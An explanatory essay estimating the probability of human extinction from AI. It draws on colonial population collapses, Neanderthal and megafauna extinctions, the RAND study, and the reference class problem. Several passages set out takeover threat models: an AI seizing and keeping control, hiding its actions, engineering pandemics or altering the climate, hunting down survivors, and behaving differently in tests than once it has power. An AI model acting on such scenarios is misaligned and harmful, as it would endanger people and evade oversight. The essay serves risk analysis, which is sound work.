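If the whole world suffered the same proportional loss as Tasmania, 50 to 130 million people would survive. Tasmania and Rapa Nui were also small islands with few places to hide or flee to. But their populations came much closer to disappearing than this comparison suggests, because so few people survived. Another two or three halvings would have left only a few families on Rapa Nui.

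The survival of descendants is also weaker evidence than it seems. Puerto Ricans have Taíno ancestry because Taíno people had children with Europeans and Africans, and many Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from women who lived with sealers. Nobody could survive an AI takeover that way. But the Mandan survived as a people, and Lovell notes that the Maya make up about half of Guatemala's population today, so intermarriage doesn't fully explain survival.

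The choice of cases biases the comparison in both directions. Writers remember Tasmania because the loss was extreme, and a fair base rate would include every meeting between a stronger and a weaker society. Europeans conquered large parts of Africa and Asia, where most populations did not fall by 90%. But a small people that died out completely might have left no record, so peoples with survivors may be overrepresented among the known cases.

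Even a complete list would supply only part of a forecast, the probability of a near-total loss once a hostile AI has gained the upper hand. Suppose, for illustration, that this probability is one in three and that a hostile AI has a 20% chance of gaining the upper hand. The chance of extinction would then be 0.3% if one near-total loss in twenty left no survivors, and 3.3% if half did. The collapses of the past five centuries support the lower figure, but only if people would survive an AI for the same reasons they survived smallpox and conquest.

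## Are extinct human relatives and other species a better comparison?

Other species are the better comparison if advanced AI behaves like a new and more capable kind of organism. Species have fared much worse when such organisms arrived than humanity has in wars and plagues. Every other kind of human has died out, and so have about half of the world's species of large mammals. Estimates of the probability of human extinction based on this record range from zero to 67%, depending mainly on whether AI resembles people or another clever animal.

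Vasco Grilo puts the risk of extinction through war close to zero but accepts part of the comparison with other species. Grilo notes that the same curve-fitting would make extinction through car accidents astronomically unlikely, but that AI is much more like a new species than like cars. Grilo expects the greatest danger from AI to be natural selection favouring AIs over people, rather than a war. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the 2023 study of forecasters, the concerned group also started from the fate of other species, whereas the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

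### Extinct human relatives

In its 300,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has shared the Earth with at least six other kinds of human.

| Relative | Where | Latest known evidence | Contact with *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo naledi* | South Africa | about 240,000 years ago | unknown |
| *Homo erectus* | Java | about 110,000 years ago | unlikely |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Philippines | 50,000 years ago or earlier | unknown |
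| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | about 50,000 years ago | possible |
| Denisovans | Asia | 50,000 to 30,000 years ago | interbred |
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia | about 40,000 years ago | interbred |

*Commonly cited dates. The latest known fossil is nearly always older than the last individual.*

*Homo sapiens* probably didn't cause all six extinctions, so a base rate of six out of six is probably too high. No trace of our species on Java is old enough to suggest that it met *Homo erectus* there. *Homo floresiensis* disappeared at roughly the time people were spreading through the islands towards Australia, so they may have played a part, but nearly all the evidence for its last years comes from a single cave.

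Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* disappeared so close together that their extinctions may well have a common cause. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* lists an extinction rate of 1 in 200,000 per year, based on how long Neanderthals lasted. At that rate, a species has about a 10% chance of dying out in any 20,000-year period, and the chance that all three would do so independently is about 1 in 1,200. The spread of *Homo sapiens* is an obvious candidate for the cause, but so is an unstable climate. Choosing the 20,000-year period after seeing the dates also makes the coincidence look more striking than it is.

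### Why did the Neanderthals disappear?

Neanderthals are the only extinct human relatives for whom there is enough evidence to test explanations of their disappearance. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts these explanations into four groups: small population size, the environment, competition with *Homo sapiens*, and interbreeding. Several could be true at once.

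There were probably only a few thousand Neanderthals, a tenth or a hundredth of the number of *Homo sapiens*. Small, isolated groups inbreed, struggle to find mates and can die out through a run of bad luck. If this is what happened, the DNA of the last Neanderthals should show inbreeding and a buildup of harmful mutations. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, using DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before the species died out. They found no sign of mating between close relatives, and harmful mutations had not built up over time. Benjamin Peter, one of the team, said that this population "does not seem to be dying out" (quoted in Day, 2026, *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*). Neanderthals in Siberia's Altai mountains did inbreed, so the causes of extinction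 may have differed between regions.

The Neanderthal population did collapse at the very end. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, that the effective population fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals in the study belonged to one maternal lineage, which seems to have spread from south-western France about 65,000 years ago, after a cold period had confined Neanderthals to a smaller area. Neanderthals had therefore already recovered from one contraction, but they did not recover from the next, which happened when *Homo sapiens* was in Europe.

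Researchers disagree about how much climate contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. Fotiadou and colleagues think the territory with a suitable climate was at its smallest when the Neanderthals vanished. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) covers an earlier period, and describes a population that shrank while its suitable territory held steady or grew. The date of the extinction in Spain and Portugal is also disputed. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) contrasts the view that Neanderthals died out there around a cold spell about 48,000 years ago with the view that they lasted until the next cold spell, about 8,000 years later, or beyond.

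Simulations suggest that climate alone was rarely enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes a model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago in which they seldom died out unless the incoming population of *Homo sapiens* grew large. ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) reports that a study led by the University of Cantabria also found that *Homo sapiens* contributed to the extinction, and that links between Neanderthal groups had helped them survive environmental change.

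*Homo sapiens* may have displaced Neanderthals without attacking them. Direct confrontations between the two species are unsubstantiated, according to the 2025 climate study, which suggests that *Homo sapiens* could have shut Neanderthals out of the best land simply by living on it. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* (2026) describes a feedback that would widen a small gap between two populations, because a larger population preserves more of its inventions and better technology supports a still larger population. If so, the winners needn't be much cleverer as individuals, as long as they are more numerous and keep what they learn. AI systems could have both advantages, since a company can run many copies of one model.

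Ancient DNA counts against the idea that Neanderthals disappeared through interbreeding. Amadei and colleagues show mathematically that small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly joining Neanderthal bands could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even without a survival advantage. If this had happened, late Neanderthals should carry increasing amounts of *Homo sapiens* DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none of the 16 Neanderthals with usable nuclear DNA from roughly the last 10,000 years of their existence had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor, although the two species overlapped in north-western Europe from about 47,000 years ago. By contrast, all 13 *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia with genomes more than 40,000 years old had Neanderthal ancestry.

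Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum, whom Day also quotes, suggests that Neanderthals were losing fertile members to *Homo sapiens* groups and getting none back. That fits the one-sided pattern, but lower survival among mixed children who grew up with Neanderthals would fit it too.

Most likely, a small population of Neanderthals, under some pressure from the climate, lost its land and perhaps some of its young adults to a larger population of modern humans. If so, a species can disappear without a war of extermination, because a similar species wants the same things. But the evidence allows plenty of other explanations, and Sahlins and Osborne (2026) argue in *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* that theories about the Neanderthals' end often reflect the fears of the time. The comparison with AI deserves the same suspicion, because it is popular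 at a time when people fear AI.

### The loss of large mammals

The evidence on large mammals is better, because many more species were involved. In the fossil record, a species has about a one in a million chance of dying out each year. At that rate, about 4% of species would die out over 40,000 years. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 34% of mammal species did, more than eight times as many.

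*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives the 34% as a share of all mammals, while Freitas-Groff gives it as a share of large and medium-sized ones. Freitas-Groff's description must be right, since most mammal species are small, chiefly rodents and bats, and few of those died out. The comparison with the background rate is therefore slightly imprecise, because the 4% is an average across species of all sizes.

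Losses were heaviest among the largest animals and varied greatly by continent. North America lost every land mammal species with an average weight of more than a tonne, including its mammoths, mastodons and giant ground sloths.

| Continent | Large genera lost | Arrival of *Homo sapiens* | Main cause, according to Koch and Barnosky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18% | evolved there | – |
| Eurasia | 36% | mostly after 60,000 years ago | climate |
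| North America | 72% | at least 15,000 years ago | people, with climate making it worse |
| South America | 83% | about 15,000 years ago | – |
| Australia | 88% | 65,000 to 50,000 years ago | people |

*A genus is a group of closely related species. The shares are commonly cited figures for mammals over about 44 kilograms. The last column follows Steinhardt's summary.*

In the decades-long debate over hunting and climate, Steinhardt relies on a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky. They concluded that a mass extinction of large, slow-breeding animals would have been very unlikely without people, but that climate change affected when and where it happened and perhaps how bad it was. The pattern across continents supports their conclusion. African mammals, which had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, lost the fewest genera, while the animals of Australia and the Americas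 had no earlier experience of human hunters. Many of the lost species had also lived through earlier ice ages and the warm periods between them.

Those who think climate was the main cause can reply that people reached the Americas towards the end of the last ice age, which makes the two causes hard to separate, and that some animals seem to have vanished before there were many people around. Poor dating weakens the second point. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (2026) simulates settlers who enter North America and hunt one kind of prey to extinction, then samples the remains as an archaeologist would. The extinction is easier to date than the arrival, presumably because the first settlers were so few. The simulation assumes that hunting caused the extinction, so it can't show that hunting caused the real ones. But it does mean that finding an animal's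 last known bones to be as old as the first known campsite is weaker evidence against hunting.

Hunters could drive a species extinct without killing a large share of the animals each year. A population of a million animals that shrinks by 1% a year falls to two in about 1,300 years. Steinhardt describes something like this on the continents, where hunting pushed birth rates below death rates and species died out over several millennia. On islands, rats, pigs and dogs that came with the settlers did much of the damage.

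### What do extinctions have in common?

Steinhardt asks why most threats don't end a species, and then which obstacles AI would face, rather than calculating a rate. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because prey evolve better defences as predators improve and predators starve when prey become scarce. Similarly, a pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs out of animals to infect. It can cause an extinction if it also lives in another species that it doesn't kill, or survives for a long time outside a host.

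People escaped both limits. They reached continents where the animals had no evolved defences, and they ate such varied food that they could kill off the mammoths and live on something else. They also hunted in coordinated groups and improved their tools faster than any animal could adapt. Steinhardt concludes that the usual cause of extinction, apart from natural disasters and habitat destruction, is a second species that the victim has had no chance to adapt to and that doesn't need the victim in order to spread.

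Steinhardt thinks AI meets the first condition because it can copy itself and adapt quickly through training, and because humans have never evolved alongside anything like it. He also thinks AI systems could learn to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas evolution adapted people to groups of about 150.

The second condition is more doubtful. At present AI depends on people to make its chips, build its data centres and run its power stations, so an AI that killed everyone would soon break down, much like a pathogen that has run out of hosts. That protection would last only until machines could do all of this work. Steinhardt's analysis therefore implies little danger of extinction from AI that still needs human labour, however clever it is.

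The comparison holds even if AI doesn't hate anyone. Steinhardt used a 2010 survey to count roughly 360 endangered species threatened mainly by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species or disease, and only 130 by hunting or fishing. Most endangered animals are in the way of something people want. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance that AI would seek human extinction and the chance that it would cause it as a side effect.

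None of this directly gives a probability of human extinction from AI. The base rate gives a 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and Steinhardt added another 10% for AI as a personal judgment. Extinction caused by AI would account for only part of that 10%.

### From lost species to a probability

Freitas-Groff does try to quantify the risk, by treating humanity as one of the species that meet a more intelligent newcomer. The share of such species that died out is then a starting estimate of the chance that humans will.

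It is hard to decide which species count as intelligent newcomers. If only humans do, the share is large. But other great apes and primates are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinction that any of them caused. Averaging over all eight great ape species divides the human figure by 8, and averaging over all primates divides it by 450.

| What died out, or is expected to | After humans | Average great ape | Average primate |
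|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of large animals | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Species of large animals | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Species of large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

*Figures from Freitas-Groff. The first row divides by 4 genera of great apes and 72 genera of primates. The last row is a projection from the species now under threat.*

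Freitas-Groff adds that each predatory mammal people introduced to an island raised the chance that a given bird species would die out by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eating mammals didn't raise it.

For the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, the benchmarks range from zero to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, and their weighted geometric mean is 0.524%, almost thirteen times lower. (Later in the same document, Freitas-Groff gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same quantities, so the decimal places mean little.)

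The two means differ so much because the benchmarks cover several orders of magnitude. An arithmetic mean adds the numbers, so the largest ones dominate it. In Freitas-Groff's full list of seventeen benchmarks, the four for humans make up more than four-fifths of the unweighted total. A geometric mean multiplies the numbers and takes a root, so a number a hundred times smaller than the rest lowers it by the same factor as a number a hundred times larger would raise it.

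For the second row of the table, the arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 18.8%, and the geometric mean is 3.3%. Adding a zero, such as the figure for plant-eaters, lowers the arithmetic mean by a quarter, to 14.1%. The geometric mean would fall to zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the smallest other value in the list. Using 0.11% here gives 1.4%, less than half the earlier result. (Freitas-Groff averages odds instead of probabilities, which changes the answer somewhat but not the pattern.) The fifty-year list includes more values near zero because it gives some weight to the assumption that AI would cause extinctions no faster than a biological species.

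The arithmetic mean is better if the columns are rival hypotheses about what AI is like, for the reason Ryan Greenblatt gave in the dispute over war. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will affect humans as humans affected large animals should put the probability of extinction at at least 5%, whatever the other columns show, because half of large animal species died out. The weights therefore matter far more than the data, and they are Freitas-Groff's judgment.

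Dividing by 450 is also hard to defend because the AI that people fear would be far more capable than a lemur. The division confuses whether AI will become dominant with what a dominant species does to the others. But a newcomer can be more intelligent without becoming dominant. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

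For the first ten years after superhuman AI exists, Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean is 1.64% and the maximum is 16.5%. Getting from 1.64% to Evan Hubinger's 10% takes a Bayes factor of about seven, compared with 55 when starting from Steinhardt's line for wars, famines and epidemics. The true factor is larger than seven because Hubinger's ten years began in 2026, not when superhuman AI arrives.

### Is humanity like a mammoth?

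Most species survived the arrival of humans. According to Steinhardt, only a few per cent have died out in the past 500 years. But the survivors are mostly small animals that breed quickly or live where people don't, while humans are large, breed slowly and occupy most of the land an AI might want. Our closest relatives, the other human species, all died out, and the great apes have done only somewhat better. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.

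A related dispute is whether AI and people would compete for the same things. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* invokes the biological principle that two species with the same way of life can't share a uniform environment indefinitely. Freitas-Groff thinks the principle has little empirical support and that the survival of so many species counts against it. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* hunted the same animals. An AI wouldn't need food, but it would use land, water and energy, so its overlap with human needs would depend on how much it built.

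Another objection is that the extinctions happened too slowly to inform a forecast for 2030 or 2100. Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago. But the extinctions were slow partly because the hunters spread and improved slowly. In New Zealand, people wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries of arriving. European hunters killed the last Steller's sea cows 27 years after Europeans discovered the species.

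Freitas-Groff adjusts for speed by counting computations instead of years. On one set of forecasts, there is about a 25% chance that AI will perform as many computations in its first ten years as all humans had performed by the time the large mammals died out. Freitas-Groff treats this as certain within fifty years. This adjustment probably overstates AI's speed. Hunters were limited by walking, breeding and finding prey, so faster thinking would have helped them only to a limited extent. AI would also face physical limits, such as the time needed to build factories.

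Humans are also far more numerous than any large mammal was and live on every continent, but numbers alone are poor protection. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. The ability to plan is a stronger defence. Steinhardt cites a 2022 study by Dembitzer and colleagues which found that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the late ice age. People can devise a defence in weeks and tell everyone else, while prey needed many generations to evolve one. That advantage would shrink against an AI that planned better and shared what it learned faster. Mammoths could not stop humans from arriving, but people can decide not to build such an AI, so planning is most useful before one exists.

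As with the colonial conquests, the biggest difference is that people design AI, training the systems and discarding the ones that behave badly. Freitas-Groff counts this as a reason to think the benchmarks are too high. He

 counts the possibility that AI could far exceed human intelligence and improve itself as a reason to think they are too low, and he leans slightly towards too low. People turned wolves into dogs, which shows how much selection can achieve, but it took thousands of years and the wolves were never smarter than the people breeding them.

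People have also introduced species deliberately and misjudged what they would do. In 1977 officials on the Pacific island of Moorea released a predatory snail to control another snail that was eating crops. Within about ten years the predator had wiped out nearly all of the island's native tree snails. The officials knew what it ate but had not tested what it would do on Moorea. Developers can test an AI many times before they release it, which gives them an advantage over those officials, provided that the AI behaves in the tests as it will when it has the power to do harm.

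## Why did past catastrophes leave survivors, and would AI?

Past catastrophes left survivors because they stopped. Epidemics ran short of people to infect, armies won or lost, harvests recovered, and some places lay out of reach. An AI that took control and kept it might not stop for any of these reasons, but we can't infer from past death tolls whether an AI could do that.

### What stopped past catastrophes

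In the standard model of an epidemic, each sick person infects R others when nobody is immune. As people die or recover with immunity, fewer can still catch the disease, and the epidemic starts to shrink once they make up less than 1/R of the population. If R is 2, this happens when half the population has caught it, and the epidemic ends after infecting about 80%. A disease that kills half of those it infects would then kill about 40% of the population, and about one person in five would never catch it.

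People also vary in how likely a disease is to kill them, so the survivors of one epidemic tend to be harder to kill in the next. Suppose half the people in a town have a 90% chance of dying if infected and the other half have a 30% chance. If everyone is infected, 60% die. Only one in eight survivors is from the vulnerable half, so a new disease with the same death rate for each group would kill 37.5% of the survivors if it infected them all. Cirillo and Taleb's curve leaves this out, because it makes every halving of the population equally hard.

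Disease alone rarely drives a species extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports that disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

Armies usually stop killing when the other side gives up, which can happen early. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940. The country surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of its population of 9 million. Including deaths from the preceding days of fighting, the share was still no more than 0.1%.

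Famines and natural disasters are mostly regional. The Great Chinese Famine killed about 1% of humanity, all in one country. A nuclear war could cause a global famine if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that more than 5 billion people would die after a war between the United States and Russia, but notes that another team expects much less smoke. Even under the first estimate, nearly 3 billion people would survive.

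Isolation also protects people if it begins in time. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on ships, and nobody there died of influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock, and about a fifth of its people died.

Many separate refuges make extinction very unlikely if their fates are independent. If 100 isolated communities each have a 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all do is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if a single cause, such as a drastic change in the climate, decides the fate of all 100 together, the chance that all die out is still 90%.

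### The RAND study

A 2025 RAND study tested how far these limits would hold against an AI trying to overcome them. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to see whether anyone could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A disaster didn't count if survivors could rebuild the population.

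The team examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that even a war using every nuclear warhead would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but they could not rule out that an AI might deliberately make the whole planet uninhabitable. Overall, they found that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible.

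The team also thought an AI could cause extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept running without people to maintain it. They thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

The need to meet four requirements is less reassuring if they tend to occur together. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is about 6%. But an AI capable of taking over power stations and factories would probably also be persuasive and able to manage without people. If those three abilities always occur together and the fourth requirement is independent of them, the chance of all four is 25%.

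The requirement that an AI aim at extinction depends on the scenarios the team chose, all of which are deliberate attacks. Vermeer writes that none of them could happen by accident. ÓhÉigeartaigh instead describes how an AI indifferent to human survival could alter the environment on a large scale for its own purposes. Such an AI would not need to aim at extinction, but it would need the other abilities on the list.

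The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a strategy that would work. The Observatory is right that RAND's study can't set an upper limit on the danger, since any method RAND missed could only add to the risk. But the possibility of unknown methods doesn't justify any particular probability, such as 10%.

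### Would an AI bother with remote people?

Several teams in the 2022 tournament argued that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to find everyone. Hadshar quotes one team's estimates of two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. If everyone outside the Sahara died, an AI would still have to kill 99.75% of the Sahara's population to get below the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors.

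The uncontacted tribes are a weaker safeguard than their total population suggests. A hundred tribes with ten thousand people between them would average 100 people each, and groups that small can easily die out unless they find one another.

Another team compared remote villagers to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate them because they pose no threat to it. A sceptic in the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned forecasters made the same point about cockroaches. Rosenberg and colleagues quote this participant asking who in their right mind would try to kill them all, including the great majority that live nowhere near people.

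People do sometimes go to that trouble, though. They removed every rat from South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic more than 150 kilometres long, because the rats were eating seabirds' eggs and chicks. An AI's decision about whether to hunt down survivors would likewise depend on how much harm it expected from them and how much effort it would take to find them. Villagers without computers pose little threat to an AI, but a very capable AI might find them with little effort.

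An AI might care more about survivors' land than about any threat they posed. One tournament team asked why an AI would confine itself to the Earth when space contains far more resources. A concerned participant in the 2023 study answered that an AI would have the fewest resources when it began expanding into space, so it would have the most reason to use the Earth's then. This answer is reasonable if the AI wants to grow as fast as possible, but not every AI would want that.

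An AI could also kill remote people without looking for them. One tournament team imagined an AI that cooled the planet because computers work better in the cold. The example is fanciful, but a change like that would reach both the Sahara and the Amazon, so the difficulty of searching every village would no longer protect anyone. The argument that remote people would survive is therefore much stronger if the AI is trying to remove threats than if it is rebuilding the planet for its own purposes.

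### An AI that stays in control

The Observatory's main objection to RAND is that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone in a single attack. It could take control after killing very few people, as the German army did in the Netherlands in 1940, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Surrender saved most of the Dutch because the Germans had no plan to kill the whole population, but it wouldn't protect people from an AI that planned to kill everyone or that needed their farmland.

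Genocides are the closest human precedent for an agent that seeks out survivors. Nazi Germany and its collaborators killed about 90% of Poland's 3.3 million Jews. Most of those who survived had escaped to the Soviet Union, beyond German control. The killing ended because Germany lost the war. If an AI controlled the whole world and could not be defeated, people could neither escape its control nor be saved by its defeat.

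Eradicating the last of a dispersed population can still be very hard. Health workers tracked smallpox from village to village and ended its natural spread in 1977, ten years after they intensified the campaign. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and hasn't yet eradicated it, partly because of wars and distrust of vaccinators. An AI in full control might face less resistance, but people, unlike viruses, can hide on purpose.

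Whether a lasting AI would eventually cause extinction depends on how the danger to the survivors changes over time. If the survivors have a constant 1% chance of dying out each year, they have about a 10% chance of being gone after ten years, 53% after 75 years and 99% after 500. If that yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that they ever die out is only about 13%. The danger would stay more like the first case if the AI kept expanding into new land, and more like the second if it left people a large reserve and never returned to it.

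*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes a mathematical model that ends in human extinction. People keep AI systems aligned by correcting them, but as the systems multiply, each receives a smaller share of that effort, until alignment disappears. If the AI population can also grow faster than the human one without people's help, the number of humans falls to zero with probability 1. In another version, each person relies on others to keep AI aligned, with the same result. Both results hold as time goes to infinity, so they give no date for extinction, and they are only as reliable as the assumptions about growth.

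A long delay would matter because the forecasts in dispute cover limited periods. In the 2023 study, a sceptic argued that an AI that never ages could reduce the human population slowly over centuries, and asked, "what would be the rush?" The study's moderator replied that people who had built one powerful AI might build a rival, so the first would have a reason to act quickly. If the sceptic is right, a persistent AI might make extinction likely in the long run while adding little to the probability for this century, and even less to the probability within ten years, which Evan Hubinger puts at 10%.

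All of this assumes that an AI could defeat governments and armies, and would no longer need people to keep it running. The AI might also have rivals. One participant in the 2023 study suggested that a large community of AIs with different interests might prefer to uphold the existing social order, and could stop any one of them from overthrowing it.

No plague could plan, and no conqueror controlled the whole world or could do without human labour. So we can't infer from the survivors of the Black Death that people would survive an AI that kept looking for them. But neither the record of past deaths nor the differences between AI and plague are evidence about whether such an AI will exist.

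### How much dispersal helps

People's resilience reduces the chance of extinction far more than the chance of other disasters. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of taking permanent control, and that in half of those cases it kills more than a tenth of humanity. The table compares the results if half of those mass killings leave no survivors and if people's wide dispersal means that only one in fifty does.

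| Outcome | Half leave no survivors | One in fifty leaves no survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | 10% | 10% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Dispersal cuts the chance of extinction by a factor of 25 but doesn't change the chances of the other two outcomes. Remote villages, for example, don't protect against a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates these outcomes for a similar reason. It argues that evidence of severe disruption doesn't establish extinction, and that a case for extinction must also explain why people could not intervene, adapt or survive anywhere.

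The forecasts in the 2023 study suggest that different views about survivors explain only a small part of the disagreement. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics', but its median for an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity was only 32 times theirs. Dividing 167 by 32 leaves a factor of about five for the groups' different views of what would follow such a disaster. If the sceptics had adopted the concerned group's view of how often such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe, their estimate would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.6%. These calculations are rough, because they use medians and because an existential catastrophe could also happen slowly.

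## How should one choose between the reference classes?

No rule determines the right reference class for extinction from AI, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each class. That decision usually matters far more than the exact estimate drawn from past death tolls.

Every event belongs to many classes, and its estimated probability depends on which one a forecaster uses. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose 60% of fifty-year-old men live to eighty, but only 35% of the smokers among them and 75% of the marathon runners. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but there may be too few marathon-running smokers to provide any. AI poses the same difficulty because it is a new technology that may also become a competitor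 more capable than people, and nothing in the past was both.

Many philosophers treated the reference class problem as a flaw in the theory that defines probability as frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main theories, except those that give no guidance about what to believe. For example, a theory that allows any consistent set of probabilities doesn't require choosing a class, but it also gives no reason to think that 34% is too high.

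Part of Hájek's answer is that every probability is conditional. The chance of extinction might be 0.1% if AI disasters resemble wars and plagues, and 34% if AI affects people the way people affected large mammals. These statements don't contradict each other, but anyone deciding what to do about AI still needs to know which condition to act on, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains. According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem either, because people still have to work out which facts should constrain their beliefs.

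Statistics can help when there are many cases. An insurer can group drivers by city, age or car, and check which grouping best predicted last year's accidents. But extinction from AI is a single case, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case.

### Picking the closest class

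Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, thinks that even events that seem unique have useful precedents. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could compare Greece's exit to other failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Tetlock would also look for precedents of this kind for the collapse of the Soviet Union.

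AI can be close to a class in more than one way, though. Freitas-Groff thinks superhuman AI perhaps most obviously belongs with past inventions, but gives more weight to the arrival of intelligent species, because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence. A class is useful for forecasting if similar causes produced its outcomes, which a shared label doesn't guarantee. A forecaster therefore needs a view about what would make AI dangerous in order to judge which class is closest, and that question is much of what the two sides dispute.

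Using only one class also leaves out the chance that it is the wrong one. Someone who is 70% sure that AI belongs with wars and plagues should not forecast as if they were 100% sure.

### Averaging several classes

Freitas-Groff averages the reference classes instead of choosing one. The weighted arithmetic mean over every class relevant to extinction gives a 3.75% probability of extinction in the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, and the geometric mean gives 0.03%.

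Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep hitting back a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones a high or low estimate relies on. A calculation with two classes makes this clear. Suppose past death tolls imply a 0.1% chance of extinction and the loss of large and medium-sized mammals implies 34%. If w is the weight on the mammals, the average reaches 10% when

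w × 34% + (1 − w) × 0.1% = 10%

which gives w = 9.9 / 33.9, or about 29%. The table repeats the calculation for other figures.

| Species class implies | Death tolls imply 0.0001% | Death tolls imply 0.1% | Death tolls imply 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| 34% | 29% | 29% | 25% |
| 11% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| 6.69% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

*Weight on the species class needed for an average of 10%.*

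Multiplying the death-toll estimate by 20,000 barely changes how much weight the species comparison needs for the combined estimate to reach 10%. If the species figure drops from 34% to 6.69%, Freitas-Groff's weighted mean for the first fifty years, no weight is enough to reach 10%. Sceptics who refine their curves for wars and plagues are therefore improving the estimate that matters least to someone who takes the species comparison seriously.

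Low forecasts also require giving the species class little weight. If death tolls imply a 0.1% chance of extinction and the species class implies 34%, the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a weight of only 0.8% on the species class. Anyone who accepts both figures and agrees with the superforecasters must be more than 99% sure that AI won't be to humans what humans were to mammoths. If the species class implies 6.69% instead, the weight could be about 4%.

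The 34% applies only once the dominant newcomer has arrived and had time to act, so a forecast with a date needs to multiply it by the chance of that happening within the period. If that chance is 50%, the 34% becomes 17%, and the weight this reference class needs for an overall probability of 10% rises to 59%. If the chance is 25%, the 34% becomes 8.5%, which is below 10% even if this class gets all the weight.

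The 6.69% estimate already allows for the possibility that AI will be no more dangerous than an average primate. A forecaster who starts from 6.69% and then gives the species class a low weight because AI may never become dominant counts the same doubt twice.

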